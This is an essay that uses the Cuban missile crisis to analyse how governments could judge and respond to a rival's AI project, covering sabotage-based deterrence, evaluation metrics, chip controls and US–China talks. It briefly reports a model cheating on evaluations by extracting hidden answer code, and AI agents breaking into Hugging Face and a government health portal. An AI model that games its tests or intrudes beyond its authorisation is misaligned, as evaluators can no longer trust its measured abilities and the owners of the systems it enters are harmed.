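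Whether a landing would have led to nuclear use is a matter of judgement. Kristensen and Norris (2012), in *Cuban Missile Crisis*, think the Soviets would most likely have used tactical weapons against Guantánamo and the invasion fleet. *Nuclear Crises, 1961–1963*, a chapter in a biography of Paul Nitze, one of the more hawkish members of the ExComm, treats nuclear use as something we now know would have happened. The editors at the National Security Archive write that the weapons would "most definitely" have been part of the first salvo.

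These verdicts are too firm, because Pliev's orders after 22 October prohibited nuclear use and soldiers would have had to bring the warheads out of storage. Khrushchev could have kept the prohibition in force and accepted the loss of Cuba. But an invasion would have been a very bad choice even if nuclear use was not certain. Soviet soldiers facing defeat would have had nuclear weapons without locks, failing communications and commanders who may have believed that they once had permission to fire. Even a one-in-five chance of nuclear use would have been an enormous risk compared with anything the United States stood to gain by removing the missiles a few weeks sooner.

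If a nuclear weapon had killed thousands of American troops, Kennedy would have found restraint very difficult. He had publicly promised full retaliation against the Soviet Union for any nuclear missile launched from Cuba at a nation in the Western Hemisphere. That threat did not clearly cover a nuclear weapon used by Soviet troops against an invasion of Cuba, so he would have had to decide under extreme pressure what it required. According to Kristensen and Norris, the United States could have used about 3,500 nuclear weapons at the height of the crisis, and the Soviet Union perhaps 300 to 500.

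The quarantine looks better in light of the hidden weapons, because it left Soviet soldiers in Cuba with nobody to fire the tactical ones at. It also gave Khrushchev time to tighten his orders to Pliev. Kennedy had delayed enforcement so that Moscow could instruct its ship captains, and the delay also let Malinovsky instruct his commanders on land. Nobody in Washington planned this benefit, because nobody there knew about the tactical weapons.

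But the hidden weapons also weaken the case for some ways of extending the quarantine. On 25 October Lee and Houser suggested forbidding submarines to travel submerged. To enforce this, the Navy would have had to pursue the four submarines even harder. Their torpedoes were the only Soviet nuclear weapons that the quarantine had brought into direct contact with American forces. Moving the interceptions to within a few miles of Cuba would have put destroyers well inside the range of the FKR-1s.

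### A sound decision and good luck

Kennedy's choice was sound given what he and his advisers knew on 20 October, though it would be unfair to credit him with avoiding tactical nuclear weapons he had never heard of. Gilpatric's handwritten notes record much the same reasons that McNamara gave in the meetings, including that a strike left "no sure way of limiting conflict". None of these reasons depended on the Lunas or the FKR-1s.

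The advisers had another reason for caution, which they used less than they might have. The intelligence agencies had just told them that the Soviets would not send missiles to Cuba, and had then gone a month without finding the missiles that were there. The advisers could reasonably suspect that the agencies had missed other things, even without knowing what. That suspicion should have counted most heavily against a landing, because American troops would have encountered whatever had been missed.

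Kennedy's readiness to invade later in the week is harder to defend. By the 27th, analysts had photographs of a rocket that could carry nuclear warheads, but the planners discounted it. Kennedy did not ask for a new assessment of Soviet equipment and what it meant for the invasion plan until after Khrushchev had agreed to withdraw, and Taylor replied in a memorandum of 2 November. If Kennedy seriously intended to land troops in the first days of November, he needed that assessment a week earlier.

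Kennedy was lucky in what happened after his decision. Savitsky did not fire, whatever he may have said at the time, and the pilot from Alaska got home. Later, Mikoyan decided that the tactical weapons were too dangerous to leave with Castro, although the Americans had never asked for their removal. If any of these events had gone differently, historians might now describe the quarantine as a reckless provocation, even though the quality of Kennedy's reasoning on 20 October would have been the same.

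Luck was not equally important to every option, however. Under the quarantine, Kennedy depended on the restraint of a few submarine crews, pilots and gunners. In an invasion he would have depended on the restraint of 43,000 Soviet troops under attack, and of the Americans who survived their first nuclear blast. A simple calculation shows why hidden weapons change the comparison. Let *h* be the chance that the rival has weapons nobody has found, *c* the chance that an option brings forces into contact with them, and *u* the chance that the rival then uses them. The extra risk of use is:

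*h* × *c* × *u*

Suppose, with invented numbers, that *h* is 30 per cent and *u* is 20 per cent.

| Option | Chance of contact | Extra risk of use |
|---|---|---|
| Invasion | 100% | 6% |
| Air strike that leads to an invasion half the time | 50% | 3% |
| Quarantine | 5% | 0.3% |

Planners cannot calculate *h* without knowing what they have missed, but it is the same for all three options. They can usually estimate *c* better, because it depends on where they send their own forces. Unseen weapons therefore add most risk to the options that bring forces into contact with them. In practice *u* will vary too, and it is probably highest in an invasion, where the defenders are losing. This makes the gap between the options wider than the table shows.

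The calculation works for weapons that a rival would fire only at nearby forces. Long-range weapons are different because they can reach the other country's cities whether or not its troops have moved. If a rival has hidden some of these weapons or finished them sooner than expected, waiting may be more dangerous than it looks. When Kennedy chose the quarantine, which gave the missile crews time to get ready, the 36 warheads for the MRBMs were already in Cuba.

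## Judging how close a rival's AI project is to completion

In October 1962 American analysts estimated to within a day when the whole Soviet medium-range missile force in Cuba would be ready. They knew what a finished launch site looked like, and aircraft could photograph the same site repeatedly. A government that feared a rival's artificial intelligence (AI) project would also want to know how long it had to act before the project was complete, but its estimate would probably be much vaguer. The danger would depend on what the software could do, which satellite photographs of the buildings would not show.

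### The proposed red line

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose that states deter each other from seeking dominance through AI by threatening to sabotage any project that comes too close. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They worry most about superintelligence, AI that is vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. A state that had it alone might develop decisive new weapons, or lose control of it and endanger everyone.

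A threat like this needs a red line, a point in the rival's progress that would trigger the response. Hendrycks and his co-authors suggest an "intelligence recursion", which they define as fully autonomous AI research and development. Companies that use AI to help human researchers have not reached it. In the co-authors' example, one AI does world-class research at 100 times human pace and is copied 10,000 times. Even if this workforce sped up progress only tenfold, it would fit a decade of AI development into a year.

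Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, wrote in a post on X that a recursion "would likely take months and be discernible and disruptable through sabotage". David Abecassis quotes the post in *Refining MAIM*, an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that favours an international halt to frontier AI development. If Hendrycks is right that a recursion would take months and be discernible, a rival would have a closing deadline it could see coming.

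According to *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), many decision makers already regard AI self-improvement as a red line. Researchers still disagree about whether and when it would set off a runaway acceleration.

### What outsiders can see and what they must infer

| Evidence | What a foreign government could learn | What it would still have to infer |
|---|---|---|
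| Data centres | Location, size and stage of construction | What the machines inside are doing |
| Chips | Roughly how many a country has bought | How many arrived by smuggling, and how well developers use them |
| Electricity | An upper limit on a site's computing | Whether the computing serves customers, training or research |
| Training runs | Little without spies or inspectors | Whether a run is going well |
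| Model capability | What released models can do | What unreleased models can do |
| Automation of research | What companies choose to publish | How much of the work still depends on people |

The physical evidence is useful because computing power strongly affects what a model can do. Hendrycks and colleagues cite a correlation of more than 95 per cent between the computing power used to create a model and its scores on standard tests. Barnett and Scher (2025) think rivals can probably see a good deal of each other's work at present, because training a leading model takes many thousands of advanced chips. They warn in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* that this could change. A government could probably forecast when a large data centre would be finished about as well as the CIA forecast when a launch pad would be.

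It would then know when the rival could begin a large training run, but not what the run would produce. Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that new algorithms, model designs and more efficient use of data may matter as much as chips, and these can't be seen in satellite images. His example is DeepSeek, a Chinese company that released a strong model, R1, in January 2025 after spending much less than its American competitors. Senior officials from two American administrations said it had surprised them.

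A company might also cross the red line without putting up a new building. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that OpenAI could already run the equivalent of about 20 million researchers, if expert-level AI needed no more computing power than today's models. OpenAI's chips can generate about 10 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) a day, and in one set of tests, models used about 500,000 tokens on a research task that would take a person a working day. The estimate could be ten times too high or too low.

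*Superintelligence Strategy* describes 10,000 copies of an AI working at 100 times human pace, which together would do the work of a million researchers. Running them would take about 5 per cent of OpenAI's computing capacity on the central estimate, with a full range of 0.5 to 50 per cent. Their experiments would also need computing, perhaps far more. Even so, a company could begin by reassigning chips that had been serving customers, in buildings that foreign satellites had been watching for years.

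Spies might fill the gap, since Hendrycks and colleagues say that an intruder could get into most companies using just one undisclosed flaw in an iPhone or in Slack, the office messaging service. Staff messages about test results would be better evidence than anything Kennedy's analysts had on Soviet warheads. But Arnold points out that access would be uneven, because Chinese companies work closely with a state that faces few limits on surveillance at home. Either side could also plant false information to make its project look less advanced. American analysts would have to follow several Chinese companies, and Chinese analysts would have to follow at least a dozen American ones.

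### Whether the warning would come in time

Abecassis thinks a red line at fully automated research would come too late, because a state that waited until then to react would have almost no room for error. He also doubts that anyone could tell when a rival had crossed the line, because each new model speeds up human researchers a little more than the last. He compares this to "salami slicing", in which an aggressor advances in steps that are each too small to justify a response.

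Drawing the red line earlier would cover a lot of ordinary commercial work, because AI capabilities are general and a developer that sets out to build a better programming model usually gets a better AI researcher too. Developers also cannot reliably predict how good their next model will be at a particular skill, such as finding software flaws. A model can improve considerably after its main training, when developers refine it or connect it to software that lets it carry out long tasks. An inspector who tested it on the day training ended might underestimate what it could do a few months later.

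Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that most projections allow months to years between the start of a recursion and superintelligence. They also argue that deterrence doesn't need a precise line. American generals have said that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring nuclear retaliation, without saying how destructive, and no rival has tested that threat by bringing down the power grid. If a recursion turned out to be too close to superintelligence, they say, inspections could help states enforce earlier limits.

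Chan and colleagues offer a way to examine the claim about months. They model what happens after full automation using a quantity *r*, the returns to research effort. When *r* is above 1, each improvement in AI software makes the next one come faster. When it is below 1, good ideas become harder to find faster than the automated workforce grows, and progress fades. Estimates from past AI research put *r* between 1.2 and 1.9 in three subfields. The authors assume that software quality first doubles in 4.5 months and that each doubling then takes 76 per cent as long as the one before. Nine doublings would take:

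4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

By then progress would be more than ten times as fast as at the start. Working through the same assumptions step by step shows how progress would accelerate over that period.

| Doublings completed | Months since full automation | Pace of progress compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 1.7 times |
| 4 | 12 | 2.9 times |
| 6 | 15 | 5 times |
| 9 | 17 | 11 times |

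A rival would have well over a year in total, which supports Hendrycks, but the timing of the acceleration supports Abecassis. For the first eight months the pace would less than double, and foreign analysts might attribute the change to a good year for the industry. Most of the acceleration would come in the last five months, when little time would be left to confirm it and respond.

The 17-month figure is too uncertain to use as a forecast. For two of the three subfields, the plausible range for *r* includes values below 1, and the model leaves out any shortage of computing for experiments. Chan and colleagues also say that future research must define precisely when such an acceleration starts. The researchers closest to the subject do not yet know how to identify that date, so an outside government could not start counting from it.

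Iskander Rehman, a political scientist at the research institute RAND, raises this problem of recognition in an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point. In the days and weeks after the Soviet Union secretly tested its first atomic bomb, British and American aircraft collected radioactive particles on paper filters. Some senior American officials still refused to believe the Soviets had tested a bomb until they saw more evidence. Rehman expects no equivalent of the paper filters for superintelligence, and thinks people may be slow to accept that it has arrived. His objection is harder to answer than the one about speed because it applies even if recursive self-improvement takes years.

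Rehman also suggests that missing the threshold might matter less than it seems. Electricity and the internet took years or decades to spread through economies, and a state may need just as long to turn a powerful AI into military strength. The deadline would then fall after the breakthrough, though nobody could say how long after.

### How hard dating is even with access to the model

Evaluators who can work directly with a model also have trouble measuring it. METR, an independent organisation that tests AI systems, uses a measure called the time horizon. METR times skilled people on software tasks, gives the same tasks to a model, and fits a curve to the model's successes and failures. The 50 per cent time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which the curve predicts that the model will succeed half the time.

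In a May 2026 notice in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks because too few of them are long. After METR (2026) enlarged the set in January, only 31 of the 228 tasks took a person eight hours or more.

METR (2026) reported in June on GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's new flagship model. OpenAI had given METR unusually good access, including a version without the normal restrictions and the model's unedited written reasoning. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same way. On one task, it extracted hidden source code containing the expected answer. Even with this access, the result still depended on how METR counted such attempts.

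| Treatment of cheating | 50 per cent time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR does not consider any of these values robust. The lowest is about a day and a half of human work and the highest is nearly seven weeks, about 24 times as long. Chan and colleagues note that time horizons have doubled about every three months since 2024. At that rate, going from the lowest value to the highest would take about 14 months. In Cuba, by comparison, analysts usually revised their forecasts for individual sites by days.

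Other errors add to this one. In March METR (2026) estimated that correcting for uncertainty in how long tasks take humans might cut the leading models' 50 per cent horizons by about 30 per cent, with a plausible range of zero to 60 per cent. Horizons also depend on the kind of work. METR (2026) reported in a January note that they were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require a model to use a computer by looking at the screen.

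Experts with access could still tell that a model had not reached a threshold, even though they could not measure how far away it was. METR relied on OpenAI's other test results and the long-term trend to judge that GPT-5.6 Sol would not make fully automated AI research possible. In July, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reported that none of the GPT-5.6 models reached the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. Such judgements will become harder as models get closer, and a foreign government would have to make them without access.

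The companies also have evidence about their own work. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) calls them the best placed to detect automated research early, by tracking how many experiments AI agents run, how long the experiments last, how often the agents make mistakes and what problems people give them. Some companies publish figures. According to Chan and colleagues, Anthropic reports that AI systems wrote more than 80 per cent of its approved code in May 2026, up from a few per cent at the start of 2025. It also reports that the share of research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from about 1 per cent early in 2026 to 26 per cent in August.

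These two figures describe the same company within a few months of each other, yet an analyst who relied on the first would think it much closer to full automation than one who relied on the second. Neither figure shows how soon the remaining work will be automated. GPT-6, a newer OpenAI model, still fails some research debugging tasks that experienced people can complete. Reporting is voluntary and uneven, and a company in a race for dominance would have good reason to stop publishing. Chan and colleagues warn that substantial automation could happen without anyone outside a company seeing it.

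### Two kinds of readiness

The distinction between emergency and full operational capability, which the analysts of 1962 applied to missile sites, is also useful for AI.

| Readiness | Missile site | AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency | Can launch some missiles if ordered | Can do the dangerous task on some attempts |
| Full | Can fire its first load together and fire again within hours | Can do the task reliably, in many copies at once |

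METR publishes 80 per cent horizons as well as 50 per cent ones, which gives some evidence of the gap between occasional and dependable success. It does not publish a 99 per cent horizon, so it does not measure full readiness in the sense of near-certain success. A 99 per cent horizon would require many more tasks, and the result would depend heavily on whether a few of them were faulty.

A model can be dangerous even if it succeeds only occasionally. One that breaks into a protected network in one attempt out of ten has about an 88 per cent chance of getting in at least once in 20 attempts if the attempts are independent, but often they are not. On tasks close to its time horizon, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Repetition helps only on the tasks with mixed results, and repeated failures might alert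 the target. But an attacker who can run thousands of attempts cheaply does not need a reliable model.

In Cuba, nine days separated the first warning that some missiles could be fired from the day all 24 launchers were ready. A government that waited for full readiness would have missed the emergency deadline. A red line at fully autonomous research has the same weakness. Suppose AI systems do nine-tenths of a research project almost instantly, while people take as long as before to do the remaining tenth. The project now takes a tenth of the time. *Superintelligence Strategy* uses this same tenfold speed-up to show the danger of a recursion, even though the research here is not yet fully autonomous.

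The real gain would probably be smaller, since a single large training run can take three months or more no matter how quickly AI systems write the code. But the example shows that much of the danger could arrive before anyone crossed the stated line.

Setting the trigger at the first sign of capability would be no better, because by that standard the deadline has already passed. Chan and colleagues describe AI systems that found better solutions than human experts to a problem in AI safety research, and an automated process that wrote a paper good enough to pass peer review at a conference workshop, but nobody proposes sabotage in response to these results. A government would have to choose a point between occasional success and full automation, where the measurements are least certain.

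### Where the comparison with a missile site fails

Soviet engineers built their sites in Cuba to a known pattern, so analysts could list what was missing and estimate how long it would take to install. Even the people running an AI project have no such pattern to follow, and the project has no endpoint at which its capability stops changing. Any estimate of when it will be complete depends partly on discoveries that nobody has made yet.

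Each Soviet missile was also in one place, so analysts could count the ones they found. Developers can copy a trained AI model to another site and run it there on any suitable chips. If analysts could date the completion of one data centre, they would therefore know when the rival might first have the capability, but not where copies of the model were a week later. Counting the copies would be close to impossible without inspectors.

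The missiles had no peaceful use, so once analysts had identified them, nobody had to ask what they were for. But the chips that could run automated researchers are also used to answer customers' questions and write commercial software. Arnold imagines American officials who see China stockpiling advanced chips and prepare to sabotage what they take to be a bid for superintelligence, when China is only building a national cloud computing service. In 1962 the main risk in the estimates was that analysts would miss a weapon, but with AI a government might also attack a civilian project that its analysts mistook for one.

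*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw on nuclear history and concluded that the comparison still has value despite such differences, since learning that a policy would fail for AI is itself useful. The most direct lesson here is about where to draw the line. Abecassis would move it back to things that outsiders can observe, such as the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. A government could tell with some confidence when those happened. But it would then be threatening a rival over equipment with many civilian uses, possibly years before anyone knew whether the project was dangerous.

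## Choosing a first response to a rival's AI project

The quarantine kept new missiles out of Cuba, and Kennedy could have lifted it with a single order. It also let Khrushchev comply before anyone had been killed. No measure against a rival's AI project has all three advantages. The nearest equivalent is halting the supply of advanced chips, but a project that already has many thousands can keep using them. A government would also have to choose its first response without a reliable estimate of when the project will be finished, because outsiders can observe data centres far more easily than they can judge what the models inside can do.

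### Comparing the possible measures

The entries below are rough judgements because governments have tried only some of these measures, and none in an acute crisis over AI.

| Measure | How soon it acts | Whether it can be reversed | Stock or inflow | Reaction it invites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand for inspection | Not until the rival agrees | Fully | Neither, unless a freeze comes with it | Delay, or a demand for equal access |
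| Halt to chip deliveries | Over months, as expected chips fail to arrive | Yes, but the rival may have found other suppliers by then | Inflow | Trade retaliation, smuggling, more home-made chips |
| Halt to rented cloud computing | Within hours | Fully | Stock, if the rival depends on rented machines | A move to other providers |
| Broader sanctions | Over months or years | Yes in law, more slowly in practice | Neither directly | Counter-sanctions |
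| Covert disruption | Quickly, if prepared beforehand | Only partly | Stock | Tighter security, concealment, retaliation in kind |
| Physical attack | At once | No | Stock, but not copies of the model held elsewhere | Military retaliation and possibly war |

A demand for inspection carries the least risk, but the rival can go on training its model while it considers its answer. McNamara objected to opening with diplomacy in 1962 for the same reason. Hendrycks and Khoja think a refusal would still be useful, because a rival that rejects transparency and hardens its data centres against attack amply confirms its intentions. They overstate this, since a company with valuable trade secrets would want to keep foreign inspectors out whatever it was building.

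Stopping chip deliveries comes closest to the quarantine. In a recent case, on 16 November 2026, the US Commerce Department tightened its export controls to keep Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in other countries' data centres. According to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, exporters now need a licence to ship such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, unless the company involved is headquartered in the United States. China's commerce ministry said it was strongly dissatisfied and threatened countermeasures.

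China has ways to retaliate. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* mentions new controls on rare earths, and notes that China's suspension of a ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to expire later that month. But President Xi Jinping met President Trump in Shenzhen three days after the announcement, and greeted him at the airport. The case suggests a supply cut need not end talks. It is a weaker guide to a crisis, because Washington did not accuse China of a particular project or say what Beijing could do to get the rule withdrawn.

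A government can cut off only what it still supplies. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that Nvidia's H200 is the best processor Chinese buyers can get under an American licence, and that they have ordered few. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said Chinese companies were trying to build their own chips and were probably many years behind. If he is right, ending H200 sales would take little away from a Chinese project in the short run and would use up one of the milder American options.

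A rival keeps the chips it has bought, but the owner of rented chips can cut off the rival's access the same day, so a rival that trains its models on rented foreign machines has more to lose from an American order than one that has bought its own. Cutting off cloud access is therefore probably the most useful measure where it applies. It would work only once, because afterwards no government would let an important project depend on a foreign provider.

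Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the supply chains for the best AI hardware are so fragile that a powerful state could block them for months or years. A blockage on that scale would also stop deliveries to allies and to the blocking state's own companies. Kennedy's quarantine, by contrast, covered a short list of prohibited goods, so an ordinary freighter could sail on after a search.

Broader sanctions put pressure on the rival's whole economy in the hope that its leaders will give up the project. Like the fuel ban that Ball proposed in October 1962, they do their damage slowly, and the rival may conclude that the real aim is to weaken the country and that stopping the project would not bring relief.

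Covert disruption means secretly interfering with a project to slow it or make it fail. It can affect machines the rival already has, but it is a poor way to make a demand. Engineers may blame a failed training run on their own mistakes, and then the project loses time without its leaders feeling any pressure to negotiate. If the engineers find the cause, they will look for other intrusions, and the attacker may lose its best source of intelligence on the project just when it needs one.

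A physical attack would do the most damage to the machines and carry the greatest risk. Moscow could have said that an air strike on Cuba was not an attack on the Soviet Union, but neither China nor the United States could dismiss a strike on a data centre on its own soil that way. The attack might also fail to destroy the model, since developers can keep copies in several places.

### What a supply cut buys

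An example with invented numbers shows how much time a halt in hardware deliveries might gain. Suppose a project needs 60 more units of computing. It can do 10 units in the first month, and new deliveries raise this by 2 units every month. It does 10 + 12 + 14 + 16 = 52 units in the first four months and finishes the last 8 after about 4.4 months in total. If deliveries stop at the start, the project continues at 10 units a month and finishes in 6 months, about 1.6 months later.

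The cut therefore gains about 1.6 months, or nearly seven weeks. It gains much less if it comes later.

| Deliveries stop | Units already done | Units per month afterwards | Project finishes after | Time gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0 | 10 | 6 months | 47 days |
| After 1 month | 10 | 12 | 5.2 months | 22 days |
| After 2 months | 22 | 14 | 4.7 months | 8 days |
| After 3 months | 36 | 16 | 4.5 months | 2 days |

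Waiting a month for better intelligence before blocking a rival's chip deliveries loses more than half of the benefit. New chips add to what the project can already do, so blocking the last deliveries before completion hardly matters. The Cuban quarantine kept its value for longer because the unfinished IRBM sites were useless until their missiles arrived.

The same numbers can be used to compare the supply cut with a measure that reduces the existing stock of machines. Suppose a government permanently disables half of the machines but lets deliveries continue. The project does 5 units in the first month, then 7, 9, 11, 13 and 15, and finishes in exactly 6 months, as it would under the supply cut. If the government also cuts the supply, the project does only 5 units a month and needs 12 months. Together, the two measures delay the project by 7.6 months, more than twice the sum of their separate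 delays, because the rival can no longer replace the machines it has lost.

Damage that the rival can repair causes a much shorter delay. If the rival repairs the disabled machines after a month, the project finishes only about eight days late. Engineers who are short of chips may also find ways to use fewer. If they cut the remaining requirement from 60 units to 48, the project would finish in 4.8 months without deliveries, only 11 days later than originally scheduled.

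A seven-week delay is useful only if the government gets something during it, such as a freeze or an inspection. Khrushchev announced that he would withdraw the missiles six days after Kennedy's speech. American and Chinese officials held their first AI dialogue in September 2026 and scheduled the second for 27 November, more than eight weeks later. At that pace, the whole delay in the example would pass between two meetings.

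### The argument over sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues want states to settle on an escalation ladder before a crisis and communicate it clearly to each other. Their ladder ranges from covert operations that degrade training runs to physical damage that disables AI infrastructure. To keep the arrangement stable, they would also place AI infrastructure far from population centres and give rivals some view into data centres. Their ladder starts higher than Kennedy's did, since the quarantine damaged nothing. Hendrycks and Khoja partly correct this by including demands for transparency and negotiation among the early steps.

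In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney compare the proposal with nuclear deterrence, which they think worked because of features that AI lacks. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, the victim can see who launched it, and enough of the victim's weapons will survive to make devastating retaliation almost certain. AI develops gradually and partly out of sight. Sabotage might not work, and a rival could rebuild its data centres or move the training elsewhere.

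They also question whether anyone would believe the threat. In 2018 the first Trump administration declared that the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. A Chinese government planning to sabotage an American project would have to weigh that risk, and might decide that American dominance was less dangerous than nuclear war. Training an AI model is also normal commercial activity today, so a state that fired missiles at a data centre would look like the aggressor.

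Hendrycks and Khoja reply that their critics are wrong to judge MAIM by the standards of nuclear deterrence. In nuclear deterrence, a state threatens to retaliate after an attack. Under MAIM, it threatens to stop a rival's project before it succeeds, as the United States has tried to stop Iran's nuclear programme. The threatening state therefore does not need weapons that can survive a first strike. The victim also does not need to know who sabotaged it, because the prospect of sabotage discourages dangerous projects either way. Hendrycks and Khoja expect opinion to change once security officials understand what superintelligence could do.

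This reply answers the objections about attribution and surviving weapons, but it makes the chance of success more important. A retaliatory threat can deter even if nobody carries it out, whereas a state that relies on prevention has to be able to stop the project. Taylor could not promise Kennedy that an air strike would destroy even all the known missiles. The danger of retaliation also remains. If American threats of nuclear retaliation deter cyberattacks, as Hendrycks and Khoja argue, they should also deter the cyberattacks on American data centres that MAIM depends on.

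Iskander Rehman and his RAND colleagues raised another difficulty, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote. A state that gives up its project under threat loses the project, and so does a state that refuses and suffers a successful attack. It may as well carry on and hope the attack fails. A simple formula makes the point precisely. Let *V* be the value of finishing the project, *q* the chance that sabotage stops it, *d* any further harm the saboteur would do, and *b* what the rival keeps or receives if it complies. The rival does better by complying only when:

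*b* > (1 − *q*) × *V* − *q* × *d*

Suppose *V* is 100 and *q* is 70 per cent, again with invented numbers. If sabotage does no further harm, refusing is worth 30, so a rival offered nothing for complying will refuse even though the attack will probably succeed. The threatening state can change that decision by making the further harm greater than about 43, which moves the two countries closer to war, or by making compliance worth more than 30.

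Hendrycks and Khoja's best answer is to aim the threat at especially risky methods, above all an intelligence recursion, and leave the rest of the rival's AI industry alone. A rival that complied could go on building AI, though more slowly, and would lose only part of the project's value. They add that a rival preparing to resist would have to spend heavily on protecting its data centres, which would slow it down even if nobody attacked. Such a limited threat works only if outsiders can tell permitted work from forbidden work.

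Wildeford and Delaney describe how the United States could refuse such limits by threatening massive retaliation for any sabotage, hardening its data centres, and concealing how far its projects had got. They call this risky but say it is not obviously riskier than a system of sabotage without agreed red lines. Hendrycks and Khoja would treat hardening as a sign of hostile intent that justified stronger measures. A government that hardened its data centres because it feared sabotage might therefore provoke the attack it was trying to prevent.

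Both sides agree that governments should discuss red lines and escalation in advance. Hendrycks and Khoja also suggest that, if talks fail, the rival would learn from the first acts of sabotage that it had crossed a line. This is the least convincing part of their case. Kennedy's advisers could not tell whether Moscow had ordered the attack on the U-2, and a failed training run would be even harder to interpret.

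### The US–China channel and dialogue

On 20 September 2026 Bessent proposed to Chinese officials in New York that the two countries alert each other to AI incidents. According to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026), the two sides did not discuss chip export controls. Five days later, at the end of Xi's state visit to Washington, the White House announced an incident channel and a regular dialogue.

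*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) quotes both governments' texts, which are nearly the same. Washington promised the next exchange "by November 2026", and Beijing said it would take place in November. The American text uses the term "super intelligence", which is Trump's preferred name for AI in general and does not limit the talks to the most advanced systems.

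In November, the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that China and the United States had confirmed the 27th as the date for the second round of their AI dialogue. Bessent and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier, had led the first. It is unconfirmed whether the second took place.

Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer communication to guard against AI's risks and keep it under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Bessent said afterwards that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks includes this agreement.

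The incident channel was still a plan in November. In Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*, Bessent lists setting it up among the aims of the talks. The two governments have several things to settle before it can work:

- They need to agree on what counts as an incident and who answers at each end. An investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* asks whether a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash would qualify.
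- Each government needs its own rules requiring companies to report serious incidents, as the technology analyst Paul Triolo explains in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Otherwise it may have nothing to pass on.
- They need a time limit for reporting and some consequence for failing to report. 玉渊谭天, in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from an account linked to China's state broadcaster, expected these subjects to come up in November.

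A working channel between Washington and Beijing would help most with accidents. In July, during a safety exercise, nearly 700 AI agents built on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had got into a government health data portal. The researcher Christopher LaRoche, quoted by The Straits Times, says it is unclear how either government would convince the other that a similar intrusion into its infrastructure was not a deliberate attack. Kennedy and Khrushchev faced the same problem when an American pilot strayed over Soviet territory on the worst day of the crisis.

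The channel would do much less to slow a dangerous project. A company could approach fully automated research without any accident, and neither government has promised to report such progress. Bessent expects the two sides to compare how they test models before release, but a developer could use a powerful model for its own research for months before releasing it.

Covert sabotage would also undermine the channel. If the United States secretly disrupted a Chinese training run and denied it over the channel, Chinese officials would have little reason to believe the next American message saying that an intrusion was an accident. A government probably has to choose between keeping the channel credible and using deniable sabotage as an early response.

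### A quick interim deal

A proposal from September 2026 would have the two countries make a rough agreement quickly and improve it later, on the grounds that a president who suddenly became alarmed about superintelligence would have no time for a normal treaty. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took three years to negotiate and two more to bring into force. A small group with poor information would make the decision instead, as in the thirteen days of October 1962.

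Under this plan, the first deal would rely on spies, satellites, inspectors and export records, because governments already have and trust them. This would allow time to develop better methods of checking, such as secure hardware that records what chips are doing. Fewer than a hundred people are thought to work full-time on verifying limits on advanced AI. The proposal's main advice is for them to concentrate on methods officials could use at short notice.

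Kennedy could choose the quarantine because the Navy had enough ships to enforce it within days and U-2 flights could show whether work on the missile sites had stopped. He and Khrushchev then settled by letter, without a treaty, but their rough terms left out the tactical nuclear warheads. A hasty AI deal might have similar gaps.

But an interim deal helps only if it stops the activity that creates the danger. An AI deal that stopped chip deliveries while training continued would have the same fault as U Thant's first proposal, which did not cover the missiles already in Cuba. Stevenson's standstill was closer to what an AI deal would need, because it would also have stopped work on the missile sites. An equivalent AI deal would halt the largest training runs and automated research. Electricity use might help inspectors check the halt to training, but the halt to automated research would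 be much harder to verify.

The comparison with October 1962 is weaker in other respects. Bundy brought Kennedy photographs of something the president had publicly said he would not accept. A president today is more likely to receive disputed test results, and the alarming ones may come from an American company. In that case he would have to restrain his own industry as well as China's. Kennedy could offer to remove some old missiles from Turkey that the United States hardly needed, but a president today would be offering to slow what his advisers might see as the country's most important technology.

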